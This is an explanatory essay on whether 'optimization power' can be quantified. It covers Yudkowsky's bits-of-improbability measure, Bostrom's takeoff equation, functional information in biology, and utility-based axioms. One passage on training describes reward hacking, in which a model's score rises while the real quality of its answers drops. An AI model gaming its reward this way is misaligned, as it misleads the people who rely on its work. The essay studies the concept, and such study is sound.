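# Can optimization power be measured and compared across search processes?

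## What optimization power means and where the idea is used

Optimization power is a term from writing about the risks of artificial intelligence. It means the strength of a process that searches many possibilities and ends up with one that ranks high by some standard. Writers apply it to biological evolution, neural network training, human engineers and chess programs, often as if each had an amount of it that could be compared with the others. The field has no agreed unit for that amount. It also has no agreed definition of optimization, formal or intuitive, according to *Optimization*, a glossary entry by Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents.

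### The vocabulary of search

A combination lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 settings. Those settings are the *search space*, the set of all candidates or outcomes that a search could produce. A thief turning the dials is a *search process*, which here means anything that produces candidates and ends with one that ranks high on some objective. The *objective* is the function or preference ordering that ranks the candidates. For the lock, it ranks the setting that opens it at the top and the other 999 tied at the bottom. Each tug on the shackle is a *query*, one evaluation of the objective at one candidate. The *baseline distribution* gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the search process had not acted, or had picked at random. If the thief picks at random, every setting has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

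Numbers like these soon become unwieldy, so people who work with them take logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times you must double 1 to reach it, which is 3 for 8, a little under 10 for 1,000, and a little under 20 for a million. The unit is the *bit*, and each bit halves the possibilities. Picking out the right setting of the lock therefore takes about ten bits. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition, so opening two such locks, which have a million joint settings, takes about twenty bits.

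Most objectives have more than two grades of success. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose 2008 essays are the starting point for several later attempts at a definition, uses a Toyota Corolla as the example in *Optimization*. Almost no arrangement of the car's roughly 10^29 atoms is a vehicle. If only the parts of the air conditioner were scrambled, the result would still be a car, but drivers would rank it lower. A tiny fraction of the possible arrangements would be faster, safer or more economical than the Corolla, so the car is optimized but not optimal. The baseline is harder to choose than it was for the lock, because someone could shuffle either the atoms or the finished parts, and the chance of getting a working car differs enormously between the two.

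Three kinds of search process recur in this literature. One is evolution by mutation and selection, in which organisms copy themselves with occasional errors, and the variants that leave more surviving copies become more common. The process involves no planning, and testing a variant takes an organism's lifetime.

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, whose behavior depends on parameters that may number in the billions. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

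A planner uses a model of how the world responds to actions to test candidate plans before carrying one out. A chess program, for instance, follows many lines of play from the current position, scores the positions they lead to, and makes the move with the best prospects.

### Minds and natural selection as optimization processes

In a June 2008 essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky describes the power of a mind as its ability to "hit small targets in a large search space". Searching possible futures is planning, and searching possible designs is invention. Yudkowsky treats natural selection and human intelligence as special cases of optimization. He grants that this is an approximation, since neither evolution nor people have consistent preferences.

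Grouping different search processes under one heading lets Yudkowsky compare them. He writes that natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He also ranks animal brains below evolution, because a beaver can build dams but cannot work out how to build a hive, and because what a cat learns in its lifetime disappears when it dies.

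The essay then turns to a forecast. In Yudkowsky's account, the processes doing the optimizing barely changed through most of Earth's history, so a roughly constant pressure produced better and better products. An AI that could rewrite itself would feed its products back into the process. Yudkowsky considers whether each further improvement would demand exponentially more rewriting, and answers that natural selection applied "roughly constant optimization power" to the human lineage and did not need exponentially more time for each step. This answer treats optimization power as a quantity, since calling it constant over millions of years requires some way of telling whether it doubled.

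The same essay uses the phrase both for the improbability of what a process achieves and for what goes into a process whose output is "optimized product". In October 2008, Yudkowsky gave a formula for the first sense in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It expresses in bits how unlikely it is that chance alone would have produced an outcome at least as good. He did not expect anyone to calculate the bits exactly for real-world problems, and offered the measure as an ideal to approximate. These essays give no formula for the second sense.

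### Bostrom's formula

The input sense is the one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made prominent. Chapter 4 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) asks how quickly a machine of human-level intelligence might become vastly more intelligent, and models the process with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

or, in symbols, dI/dt = O/R. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the book's glosses of the two terms on the right. Optimization power is quality-weighted design effort, the work that people or machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence.

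How intelligence grows over time depends on how O and R change as I increases. Suppose the system contributes to its own improvement in proportion to its intelligence, while outside researchers contribute a fixed amount, so that O = αI + β. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, growth is hyperbolic, and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date, 18 months after the start in Bostrom's version. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) adds a case that Bostrom left out, in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. The growth rate then levels off at a constant, and intelligence increases almost linearly.

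With these definitions the equation is always true, because dividing the effort by the effort per unit gained always gives the units gained. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, marks this step of the argument as "true by definition". The equation becomes informative once somebody measures the effort separately. Bostrom, for example, supposes that computing systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant optimization power, which would mean that recalcitrance has been falling. Thorstad answers with economists' estimates that the research effort behind each doubling of hardware capacity rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The quantity they dispute is labor and money adjusted for quality, which a laboratory could double by hiring even if the new staff never found a better design. Yudkowsky's bits depend on the design, regardless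 of how much was spent on staff.

### Benthall's complaint and Armstrong's reply

Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for a definition soon after the book came out. In *What is optimization power, formally?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2014, he reported that he had checked every reference to optimization power in the book's index and found no definition. The equation came closest, but he called it "an empty definition" because it explained one vague term using others. He wrote that Yudkowsky's measure shows how strongly an outcome suggests that some optimizer was at work, but does not help identify the pace of AI development. He considered Alex Altair's *mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012) promising but inconclusive. He was also surprised that nobody had turned to computational complexity, the established theory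 of how much computation a problem requires.

Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, had already criticized Yudkowsky's measure and pointed Benthall to those criticisms. Benthall asked him about the term's use in arguments about how fast AI might take off and how dangerous it might be. Armstrong answered that "as an informal concept, it's a good one", and better than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally.

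Benthall's complaint was a little too strong. "Quality-weighted design effort" is a definition of sorts, and economists do try to estimate such things. In his later paper, he makes the narrower point that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, and accepts that the model is still useful for spelling out intuitions. This is close to Armstrong's view. But Bostrom's chapter needs more than intuitions, because it goes on to distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth, and those terms have no informal meaning that would support the distinction.

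### Optimization pressure in training

Machine-learning researchers now use a related phrase, "optimization pressure", mostly when they discuss reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score without doing the task better. Researchers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that imperfectly approximates human judgment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the typical failure to too much pressure, with scores continuing to rise past some point while the actual quality of the answers drops. Experimenters can increase this pressure, but in practice they do so through a stand-in, such as the length of training or the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point.

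Stand-ins like these work well enough within one method, but comparing methods is harder. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares three: changing a model's weights, generating several outputs and selecting among them, and rewriting the prompt. It notes a common explanation that more expressive kinds of optimization allow worse reward hacking. A fair test of that explanation would apply the same amount of optimization with each method, but it is not obvious how many prompt revisions equal a thousand gradient steps.

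A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes distinguishing power from effort or pressure. Power would be what an outside observer sees, regardless of how the search works. Effort or pressure would be closer to the number of rounds of search multiplied by the resources each round uses, and would depend heavily on the search method. Dovetail uses "optimization power" for a third quantity, optimization per unit of time, by analogy with physics, where power is energy per unit time. Under that convention, a thief who opens the ten-bit lock in five minutes has ten times the power of one who takes fifty, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gives both the same score.

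### Result, cost and breadth

The competing usages of "optimization power" reflect three different questions about a search process: how good its result is, how few resources it used to find that result, and how many problems it succeeds on. In Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", "optimization" corresponds to the first question, "efficient" to the second, and "cross-domain" to the third.

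Result, number of queries and breadth can rank the same searches differently, even in a simple case like opening a three-dial lock. Suppose one thief tries the 1,000 settings in order until the lock opens, which takes about 500 queries on average. Another has a stethoscope and a badly made lock in which each dial clicks at its correct digit. Working one dial at a time, this thief needs at most 30 queries. Both thieves open the lock, so their results are equal. The second thief uses far fewer queries, but the first thief's method is broader because it also works on a lock that makes no sound.

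The result alone is a poor guide to what most people mean by power. A commenter under *Optimization* points out that if we ignore evaluations, time and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. In the essay, Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used. He calls evolution stupid by human standards in this sense, because it used a global ecosystem and an immense amount of time to build the butterfly.

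Dividing by resources requires deciding which resources to count. Another commenter says that with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet he might put together a motor vehicle, whereas on a desert island he would manage a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replies that this is why he speaks of optimization processes rather than optimizers, since building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. That is reasonable, but the history of science must then be counted as a resource too, and few people comparing an engineer with evolution have counted it.

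Breadth matters most to people who want to define intelligence. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes several definitions. The one by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter requires success "in a wide range of environments". Ray Kurzweil's emphasizes the best use of limited resources, including time. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's is based on rapidly finding an adequate solution in an immense search space, so it covers both the result and the time taken to find it, but not breadth.

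### Rankings and quantities

A scalar is a single number, and how much information it carries depends on its scale. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order matters. Mineralogists give topaz a hardness of 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but the difference in hardness between corundum and diamond is much larger than that between topaz and corundum. The labels 8, 9 and 50 would rank the three stones just as well. On a *cardinal* scale, the sizes of the numbers also matter. Differences in degrees Celsius are meaningful, though 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Mass has a true zero, so its ratios are meaningful too.

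A claim such as "engineers are better optimizers than evolution" needs only an ordinal scale, but even that can be unavailable. The two thieves can't be ranked overall until somebody decides how many extra queries greater breadth is worth. Three chess programs can't be ranked by who beats whom if the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

Bostrom's equation requires a cardinal scale because it divides one quantity by another and equates the result with a rate. Claims about exponential growth require one too. Suppose a machine's intelligence is 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years. Taking base-2 logarithms turns these numbers into 0, 1, 2 and 3, which keeps their order but makes the growth linear. If intelligence were only a ranking, neither description would be more correct.

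Bits of improbability are cardinal, so twenty bits is twice ten, and the extra ten mean the target is about a thousand times smaller. The result is not necessarily better by a comparable amount. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Armstrong described an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits more complicated to find than the human one but only slightly better, and wrote that such a machine "is not one to fear".

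## Measuring an outcome by how improbable it would be by chance

Yudkowsky's measure takes three inputs: the possible outcomes, an ordering that ranks them, and a baseline distribution. To score an outcome x, add up the baseline probabilities of x and of every other outcome that ranks at least as high. Then take the base-2 logarithm and reverse its sign:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

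An outcome scores 10 bits if random draws would do at least as well once in 1,024 tries on average. Yudkowsky's example in *Measuring Optimization Power* is a play at least as good as Shakespeare's. Shuffling a book's letters at random would take well over a trillion attempts to produce one, so the play would score more than 40 bits.

### An example with eight states

Armstrong worked through a small example in June 2012. Eight states of the world, X0 to X7, are equally likely, and a system values them at 0 to 7. If the system brings about X7, only one state in eight is as good, so it scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it manages X6, two states are at least as good, and it scores 2 bits. X4, the fifth value counting up from 0, is in the top half and earns 1 bit. The other states follow in the same way:

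| Outcome | States at least as good | Baseline probability | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X7 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| X6 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| X5 | 3 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| X4 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| X3 | 5 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| X2 | 6 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| X1 | 7 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| X0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The steps in bits get larger toward the top of the ranking. Moving from X0 to X1 adds 0.19 bits, while moving from X6 to X7 adds 1 bit. The values 0 to 7 only put the states in order. If X7 had a value of ten trillion, it would still score 3 bits, which is why some theorists have tried to build a measure from utilities instead.

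Scores on independent problems add up, as they did for the two locks. In Armstrong's example, a system reaches the top quarter of outcomes on one problem (2 bits) and the top eighth on another (3 bits). Random choices would do at least as well on both problems one time in 32, which is 5 bits.

Bits from separate problems add up only if the joint target is to do at least this well on each problem. Suppose a system reaches X6 on two copies of the eight-state problem. Of the 64 possible pairs of results, four are at least as good on both, so the pair scores 2 + 2 = 4 bits. If the target is instead a total value of at least 12, six pairs qualify, because 5 and 7 in either order also add up to 12, and the score drops to 3.4 bits.

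### What chance scores

A process that does no optimizing usually scores more than zero, because only the worst state scores zero. A random pick from the eight states scores 1.09 bits on average, the mean of the last column in the table.

With finer grades of outcome, this average rises toward log₂ e, about 1.44 bits. On a continuous scale, the probability u of matching or beating a random draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and −log₂ u averages 1.44 over that range. Ties lower the average. A thief who picks one random setting of the three-dial lock averages only a hundredth of a bit, since the 999 wrong settings tie at the bottom and score zero.

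An offset of 1.44 bits is small compared with a score of 50 bits, and luck produces a score of k bits or more at most one time in 2^k. The offset matters more when someone adds many small scores. Ten random picks from the eight-state problem, scored separately, total 10.9 bits on average, slightly more than the thief scores for opening the lock. Ranking all ten results on a single scale avoids this accumulation, because a random draw from any one ordering averages at most 1.44 bits.

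### The same formula in biology

Biologists had the formula before Yudkowsky published it. In 2003, Jack Szostak introduced *functional information* as a way to describe RNA molecules by how well they do a job, such as binding to another molecule. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, define it as

I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

where F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function to at least degree E. The configurations are the search space, the degree of function is the objective, and counting each configuration equally gives a uniform baseline.

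Hazen and colleagues' simplest example is a ten-letter message telling a fire department about a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN and MAPLENMAIN would probably work, and some misspellings might. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible strings would get a quick response. That is about one in 2^37, or 37 bits.

A laboratory study found eleven classes of RNA that bind to GTP, a small molecule that cells use. Binding ten times as strongly took about ten more bits, meaning that such strands were about a thousand times rarer among random sequences. This shows, for one function, how much more improbable an outcome becomes as its quality rises. Armstrong's AI, whose ten-thousand-bit solution is barely better than the human one, would gain very little quality for its added improbability.

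The number of bits need not rise steadily as the outcome improves. Hazen and colleagues also generated ten million random programs, each 300 instructions long, in Avida, a platform for simulating evolution. They counted how many times each program performed a logical operation called NAND. The bits rose smoothly with the count over most of the range, but jumped between 48 and 49 executions and again between 58 and 59. They suggest that a whole family of solutions reaches its limit at each jump, so programs that perform NAND even once more are much rarer, though the improvement is trivial.

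Sampling also limits how high a score anyone can measure directly. With ten million random programs, nobody can estimate a fraction much smaller than one in ten million, which corresponds to a score of about 23 bits. RNA experiments start with as many as 10^16 strands, which raises the limit to about 53 bits, but a strand of 100 units can score up to 200 bits.

Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, propose as a law of nature that functional information increases whenever selection for a function acts on many different configurations of a system. They apply this law to minerals and stars as well as organisms. They concede that nobody can yet calculate functional information for most complex systems, because finding one working configuration generally doesn't reveal how many others would work as well.

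Functional information is a property of a configuration, regardless of how the configuration arose. An RNA strand that a chemist designs has the same number of bits as an identical strand that evolved. Biologists can therefore use the formula without deciding which process produced the configuration, but anyone measuring optimization power has to decide.

### Bigger spaces and harder problems

According to Wong and colleagues, functional information can rise because a system performs its function better or because the space of possible configurations grows. The second possibility is a problem if we use the same measure to score a search process, because the score can rise even when the system performs no better.

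Armstrong credits an example of this to Tim Tyler, a critic of the measure. An agent has to print a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer allows up to ten digits, there are 10^10 possible printouts and the agent scores 33 bits. If it allows twenty, the agent scores 66 bits, even though the task is just as trivial and the agent does the same thing.

A bigger space does not always inflate the score. In the fire example, a message that begins FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST will summon the fire department no matter what follows. Each further letter multiplies both the number of messages with this beginning and the number of possible messages by 26, so the fraction of messages that begin this way stays the same. A bigger range does inflate the printer's score, because every number added is worse than the ones already there.

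The measure can also give an easy problem and a hard one the same score. A commenter under *How to measure optimisation power* compares two puzzles. In the first, the solver receives x and z and must find the y for which x + y = z, which takes only subtraction. In the second, the solver must make a logical formula true by choosing true or false for each variable, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. If y is a 60-digit binary number and the formula has 60 variables and one solution, a random guess has the same chance of success in both puzzles, so both solvers earn 60 bits. The commenter objects that a definition is not very useful if it rates a calculator program equal to a machine that can solve every puzzle of the second kind.

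Another commenter raised a similar case with Yudkowsky in 2008, saying that a process that climbs a single hill seems less powerful than one that finds the highest of many peaks, even if the two summits are equally improbable. Yudkowsky answered that he was not trying to measure how much effort a problem takes. One kind of search might get stuck where another would succeed immediately, so effort depends on the searcher and is measured separately.

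This answer is consistent, but it greatly limits what the measure can establish. Bits of improbability can show that a process did something chance would not have done without showing that the task was difficult.

### Kings, peasants and unlimited time

Armstrong pointed out that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant, because the king's servants carry out his wishes and the formula measures only the result. Similarly, a naive search program running across the whole internet can outscore a much better program on an early computer. Armstrong did not see this as a flaw, because he wanted to measure how powerful a system actually is.

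A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) is less comfortable with this. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a person's score may depend mainly on where they are. The score also depends on what they want. Someone who is happiest watching television at home gets their most preferred outcome every evening, and the commenter hesitates to call that a lot of optimization power.

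Extra time has much the same effect as extra servants. The thief who tries every setting of the lock in order will eventually open it and score ten bits. If the police arrive after ten tries, the same method succeeds one time in a hundred and averages a tenth of a bit. In the 2012 discussion, a critic complained that the measure could "award a brain-dead algorithm full marks". The reply was that the score depends on the outcome achieved. If people will destroy an AI after a year unless it produces something, and its exhaustive search is still running at that point, it scores zero.

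The critic largely accepted this, but pointed out that someone still has to specify the limits, because ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it get different scores. That seems right, since the score depends on both how long the search runs and what machine it runs on.

### A coin that always lands heads

Suppose we rank the outcomes of 30 coin flips by the number of heads, and all 30 land heads. Measured against a fair coin, this result scores 30 bits. But a two-headed coin would get the same score every time without any search.

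Yudkowsky discusses this coin and the opposite problem. Any particular sequence of 30 flips is as improbable as 30 heads, so a jumbled sequence would also score 30 bits if someone claimed afterward that a mind had wanted exactly that sequence. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists the general problem among its difficult cases: one can say that whatever a system does was its target.

Yudkowsky's answer relies on the length of descriptions. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 30 flips as the goal takes 30 bits, which cancels the 30 bits that the goal would explain. A claim about goals is worth making only if it shortens the full description of what happens. "It wants heads" is short enough to meet this condition for the two-headed coin, so Yudkowsky adds that there must be no better description that doesn't mention goals. This excludes the coin, because "the coin always comes up heads" is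 a better description. Describing a process as optimization is useful when people can predict the end result but not the steps toward it.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that this criterion depends on the observer's knowledge. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* asks whether an asteroid optimizes, given that astronomers can predict its path years in advance. A sufficiently good predictor would not have been surprised when Tesla and SpaceX succeeded, though Elon Musk may look like a powerful optimizer. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes more generally that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer". Another replies that the measure is how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present, whatever the observer actually believes.

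Yudkowsky also treats high scores as strong evidence that an optimizer is at work. One reader compared this to a common mistake with p-values, which give the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is operating. The strength of the evidence also depends on what an optimizer would probably have done. If any optimizer present would have scored at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

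### The world without the optimizer

Yudkowsky's essay first sets the baseline by counting all possible outcomes equally, and later by using their probabilities "in the absence of optimization". The two baselines can give very different measurements, even for the lock. Opening it counts as ten bits compared with a random choice. Without the thief, the lock would be open only if its owner had left it open, and if that happens one time in a million, opening it counts as twenty bits.

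MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel explicitly choose a default distribution, which represents beliefs about the outcome if the agent does not act or takes some default action. The commenter who gave the taco example calls working out this distribution "the entire problem, basically". To say how much less likely a taco is in the desert, one must already know what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was for.

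In 2012, Altair asked what it means to remove an optimizer. It could mean that the optimizer's matter is gone, that the matter is present but not acting, or that the optimizer never existed. It is fairly easy to imagine one of these for an AI in a box, but much harder for evolution or a forest fire.

Armstrong found a related problem in the eight-state example. A full description of a final state includes whether the optimizer exists in it, so the eight equally likely states are worlds without the optimizer, while the state it brings about is a world with it. Saying that the optimizer "reached X6" treats two worlds as the same apart from the optimizer. It is hard to say what that means when the optimizer may have changed many other things.

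One of Altair's readers suggested a baseline that leaves the machine in place and replaces its output with random noise. For an AI connected to the world by a network cable, every possible signal along the cable would be equally likely. This separates skill from physical power. A king who gives random orders still has servants to carry them out, so the real king gets credit only for giving better orders than random ones. A paralyzed person isn't penalized for failing to raise an arm if no signal from the brain could raise it.

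Altair objected that random output is a poor stand-in for doing nothing because it can be very destructive. A car with random controls jerks around and hits things, whereas an empty car stays parked. If random driving leaves the car undamaged one time in 1,000, keeping it undamaged counts as about ten bits of optimization against that baseline, but zero bits against the parked car.

The same reader proposed a way to measure natural selection. One would list all the mutations that occurred in a population over some period and note which became universal, then compare the population's reproductive success with the average for imaginary populations that kept random subsets of the list. Biologists might be able to estimate this. The measure counts only the sorting of mutations and treats the existing organisms and their environment as given.

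People also use their own abilities as a baseline for judging improbability. Yudkowsky noted in 2008 that solutions humans find easily seem probable to them, so they give credit only for solutions that would take them some effort. By that standard, a machine that finds a solution obvious to humans has achieved nothing. He gave this as one reason people said there had been no progress in AI.

In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), Abram Demski argues that building the baseline requires a way of detecting agents. He uses Yudkowsky's example of a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict which way the friend driving will turn, but expects to arrive on time. If the trip has ten intersections with three choices at each, and only one route is fast enough, a driver who turned at random would arrive on time once in 59,049 trips. Arriving on time therefore counts as nearly 16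 bits of optimization.

The passenger, however, believes that the turns are unpredictable but a timely arrival is almost certain, so the arrival counts for almost no bits. To get the 16 bits, the passenger has to set aside the belief that the driver is competent while keeping all other beliefs, including those about the streets and the car. Demski suspects that any precise procedure for doing this would include an "agency detector". The measure would then be useful for checking agents that someone had already found, but not for finding them.

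Altair replied that people do this kind of forgetting quite well. To judge how competent a friend is, he imagines what a typical person would do in the same situation and compares the results. Sometimes there is nothing to forget. If someone climbs a hill expecting forest and sees a grid of suburban houses, their expectation is already a baseline without the builders. Demski agreed that this works in many cases, but doubted that a satisfying mathematical version could do without a separate way of detecting agents. His doubt matters little for a program whose inputs and outputs an engineer has labeled, but more for evolution, which has no such boundary.

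### Whole systems and shared baselines

One response to the cases of the king and the exhaustive searcher is to score the whole system, which in the 2012 discussion meant the agent together with its code, hardware and available power. The king is then scored together with his servants. This score is well defined once the baseline is fixed, but it doesn't measure the algorithm separately. Comparing two algorithms therefore requires running both with the same resources.

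Another response is to compare only processes that have the same objective and baseline. Suppose one agent prints 0 and another prints 999. On the ten-digit printer they score 33.2 and 23.3 bits, and on the twenty-digit printer 66.4 and 56.5. The gap is about ten bits on both printers, because the size of the space cancels out when the scores are subtracted.

The baseline still determines the size of the gap. If a random printout were 0 half the time and a number from 1 to 999 the other half, the gap would shrink to one bit. The agent that printed 0 would still be ahead, because the objective alone determines how single outcomes rank, and it ranks 0 above 999. Averages over uncertain outcomes, however, can change order when the baseline changes.

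A shared baseline works for comparing two programs on the same test problem. It helps less in comparing an engineer with natural selection, because the two rarely select from the same candidates by the same standard.

### Starting states instead of a missing optimizer

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) treats the optimizer and the thing it optimizes as one system, so there is no need to remove the optimizer. It defines an optimizing system as a physical process in which some part of the universe moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations. The process must do this from any starting point in a broad region, called a basin, and despite disturbances along the way.

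The thief with the stethoscope and the clicking lock form such a system. The lock ends up open whatever its initial setting, and if someone spins a dial halfway through, the thief can find the click again. Mathematicians call the target of such a process an attractor. A system with a deep and wide basin is a robust optimizing system in Flint's terms, but this doesn't give it a score in bits.

Flint's account can sometimes still identify an optimizer within the system. As Demski reads it, the optimizer is a region where a very small disturbance can push the whole system out of its basin. Turning a dial makes little difference to the outcome, but damaging the thief's hearing could ruin the attempt.

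Altair keeps Yudkowsky's bits and compares starting states. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), he takes the score of the state that a system reaches after a certain time and subtracts the score of the state where it started. He then averages this gain over a set of starting states. The amount by which a particular gain exceeds the average is what he tentatively calls counterfactual optimization:

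counterfactual optimization = gain from this start − average gain over all starts

In the eight-state example, suppose X0 leads to X7 and every other state stays where it is. Starting from X0, the system gains 3 bits. Subtracting the average gain over all eight starts, 3/8 of a bit, gives a counterfactual optimization of about 2.6 bits. If every state leads to X7 instead, the gain from X0 is still 3 bits, but the average gain rises to 1.91 bits, so counterfactual optimization falls to 1.09 bits. The measure gives a lower value for reaching X7 from X0 when the system also reaches X7 from other states.

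Altair defends this consequence in his exchange with Demski, writing that if most paths climbed about as far as the observed one, the process would "rightly not register as an optimizer". The two-headed coin therefore does not count as an optimizer, since it ends up heads from any starting position and has an average counterfactual score of zero.

Flint's definition supports the opposite conclusion, because reaching the target from many starting points makes an optimizing system robust. Altair presented his comparison as Flint's idea, but Demski found no such step in Flint's work. *Defining optimization* lists attractors among its difficult cases, under the label "boring optimization".

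Altair's method also needs a baseline, because someone has to choose the starting states and how to weight them. He accepts this, writing that optimization is "only meaningful relative to some other expectation". In the example where every state leads to X7, averaging over only X0 and X7 would raise the score for starting at X0 from 1.09 bits to 1.5 bits.

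## Whether a better single number can be built from utilities

Every version of the bit count described so far uses only the order of the outcomes. Suppose a search ends with the second-best of three equally likely outcomes. It scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel think the search should score higher in the first case.

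In *mathematical measures of optimization power*, Altair noted that an optimizer's result would look less impressive if the better outcomes it missed were vastly more valuable, and more impressive if the worse outcomes it avoided were vastly more terrible. The optimizer's score in bits leaves out this information, so it would be the same in either case.

### Utilities without a unit or a zero

A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how much an agent values it. The numbers come from choices between gambles. Suppose an agent ranks three outcomes and would be equally happy with the middle one for certain or with a gamble that has a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst. If the worst has a utility of 0 and the best has 4, the middle one has 3. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles are consistent in a few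 basic ways acts as if it were maximizing *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Their theorem doesn't fix the unit or zero point of the utility scale. Utilities of 100, 130 and 140 describe the same preferences as 0, 3 and 4. As with degrees Celsius, only comparisons between differences are meaningful. A search that raises expected utility by 2 on the second scale raises it by 20 on the first, so the raw gain can't serve as a measure of optimization power.

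### Averaging bits over uncertain outcomes

Armstrong found a related problem in 2012. In his eight-state example, X7 scores 3 bits and X4 scores 1. Suppose a system is equally likely to reach either. Bits of improbability resemble entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If they combined the same way, we would average the two scores and add one bit for not knowing which state will occur. The total would be 3 bits, the same as for reaching X7 with certainty, even though the system reaches the lower-scoring X4 half the time.

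Without the extra bit, the gamble and X6 both score 2 bits. If X7 has a utility of ten trillion instead of 7, the scores don't change, but the gamble is worth about five trillion and X6 is worth 6. If X6's utility then rises to ten trillion minus one, the scores are still tied at 2 bits, but X6 is worth almost twice as much as the gamble.

Armstrong also tried treating every mixture of the eight states as a separate outcome, with a uniform baseline over the mixtures. Certainty of X7 is then one point among infinitely many, so it has probability zero and scores infinitely many bits. If scores were still averaged, a gamble with a 1 in 10^1000 chance of X7, and otherwise X0, would also score infinitely many bits, though nearly every other mixture is better. He concluded that averaging must be dropped and that anyone using the measure would have to include the mixtures in the list of outcomes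 from the start. This made him uncomfortable, because a mixture is supposed to express only uncertainty about which outcome will occur.

### Six conditions

In August 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether any formula based on utilities could do better. Their model was Claude Shannon's theory of information, which turned a vague idea into a quantity with a unit. In *Optimisation Measures*, they consider functions OP(p, q, u), where p is the baseline distribution, q is the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, and u is a utility function over finitely many outcomes. They propose six formal conditions:

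1. Continuity: a small change in p, q or u changes the score only slightly.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
3. Invariance under translation: so does adding the same number to every utility.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: if q has the same expected utility as p, the score is zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: against the same baseline, a distribution with higher expected utility scores higher.
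6. Convex-linearity: if an action produces q with probability λ and r otherwise, its score is λ times the score of q plus 1 − λ times the score of r.

Conditions 4 and 5 together make the score positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. Convex-linearity lets the score of an action be an average of scores for single outcomes, just as Shannon's entropy is an average of the information in single messages. A seventh, informal condition requires the measure to be "interesting and not weird". It should offer some insight that expected utility doesn't provide, and it shouldn't behave erratically.

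The conditions need a small correction because they conflict for an agent that values all outcomes equally. Under condition 2, shrinking a set of utilities toward zero leaves the score unchanged, but condition 4 requires a score of zero when they reach zero, which breaks continuity. The rest of the argument works if u ranks at least one outcome above another.

Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over q, satisfies the two invariance conditions and convex-linearity but fails the other three. The paper's counterexample to strict monotonicity has three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes scores higher, at half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is only 2. That is lower than the expected utility of picking one of the three at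 random, which is 2.33.

The same example shows that the score is not continuous in utility. If the utility of the worst outcome rises from 0 to 2.99, the middle outcome still scores 0.58 bits. At 3 the two tie, so every outcome is at least as good as the middle one and the middle one's score drops to zero.

### Why only expected utility remains

Proposition 1 of *Optimisation Measures* identifies all the measures that meet the six conditions. In a slightly simplified notation, they have the form

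OP(p, q, u) = a × (expected utility under q − expected utility under p)

where a is a positive scaling factor that can depend on p and u but not on q. Doubling all the utilities must halve a, so that the score stays the same.

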